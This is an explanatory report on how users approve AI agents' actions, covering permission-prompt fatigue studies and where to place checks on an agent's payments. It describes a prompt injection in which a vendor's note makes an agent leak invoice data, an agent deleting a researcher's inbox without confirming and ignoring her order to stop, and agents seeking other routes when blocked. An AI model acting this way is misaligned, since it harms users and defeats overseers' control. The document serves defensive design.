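*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement of how users respond to permission prompts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm replace one prompt with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

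Anthropic was defending its decision to replace these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Dana would. But low stakes don't easily explain why they got worse during a session, because the stakes never changed.

People do somewhat better at confirming actions when they can see more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four displays. In one example, a user wants the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A vendor's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into the file for the auditor. The request to send this file then looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient.

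| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Chance could account for the improvement in the last row. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than someone who sees one unsafe request a year.

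In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants without a software background supervised 18 actions by a simulated agent, seven of which went beyond the task. Those asked to approve each action separately let through about 40% of those seven.

Those studies each lasted a single session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code over about seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and reviewers commented on the code about a fifth less often as they gained experience. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality to rule this out.

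Dana's firm could measure how carefully its reviewers check proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal, and occasionally inserting a wrong proposal that the system blocks from taking effect. If Dana approved a planted payment to the wrong account, the firm would learn, without losing any money, that her approval wasn't adding much protection.

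### Where to put the check

Dana can approve an action only if the system asks her first. A model under attack can't reliably decide when to ask, because the text that steers it towards a harmful action can also steer it away from asking.

Four places could hold a check, and each gives access to different information:

| Place | What a check there can use | What it lacks | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
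| Model's prompt | The task and everything the model reads | Any power to enforce the rule | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Agent program | The task, each requested action and, in designs like CaMeL, the source of each value | The real effect of a click, and Dana's own clicks | The agent's developer |
| Browser | The page, the form's contents and the route by which a click arrived | The task, and what each form does on each site | The browser's maker, and someone to write rules for each site |
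| Service | The exact payee and amount, and the account's permissions | The task, and whether an agent is acting | The service and the agent's developer |

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest safeguard to add and the weakest. Yan describes a case with no attacker, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

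The agent program can refuse an action regardless of what the model writes. Anthropic's automated check blocks actions this way, but it uses a model to judge each action, so it can make mistakes too. In tests by Apollo Research, a safety company, the check missed 12% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks before it was improved and 7% afterward.

A browser could protect Dana even on sites that weren't built for agents. Foerster and colleagues mention one such design, CeLLMate, which restricts the web requests that a browser agent may send. But the browser needs a rule specific to the accounting site to recognise a new payee, and a redesign of the site could break that rule.

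The service is the best place for the final comparison because it has the values that will take effect and every route to the payment ends there. The second reason matters because agents tend to look for another route when blocked, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes. The service still needs the agent program to send it the permission Dana granted. Few websites are likely to build this check soon, so on most sites the agent program will have to do the checking, with help from the browser where possible.

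### When nobody can list the actions

All of these checks compare an action with something Dana has already decided, but "Deal with this month's invoices" contains very few decisions. In a CaMeL test where the task was to read a file and follow its instructions, the privileged model wrote a loop that would carry out whatever the file contained. With the policies off, this let an attack succeed. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes other designs that protect agents by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. That restriction is sensible for a payment agent, but people buy general assistants to do arbitrary tasks.

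The agent could start with permission only to read and ask for more as needed. If 40 invoices arrive in September and Dana takes 33 seconds over each request, as the volunteers did with the clearest display, approving the payments will take her 22 minutes. She may well turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

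Letting users write general rules in advance worked badly in Yan's study. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants with these rules let through about 60% of the actions outside the task, compared with about 40% for those who were asked about every action. Most of the harm in the group with rules came from requests that participants approved when asked.

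Asking Dana once, after the agent has read the invoices, would probably work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some must reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they worry about safety, but the higher rate suggests that people do read plans.

Dana's agent could list all 40 payments, and conventional software could compare the list with the firm's supplier records. Suppose 36 go to existing suppliers, with unchanged account numbers and amounts within a limit set by the firm. Dana could approve those together and check the other four individually, which would take a little over two minutes at the same rate, plus a phone call to any new supplier. The site would then issue one exact permission for each payment. An inflated bill from a real supplier could still get through if it stayed below the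 limit.

The software shouldn't widen these permissions just because Dana keeps approving them. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, so it isn't good evidence of what a person wants in future. Even if Dana has approved 36 payments to Northgate Timber's usual account, the agent should still have to ask before sending the next one to a different account.
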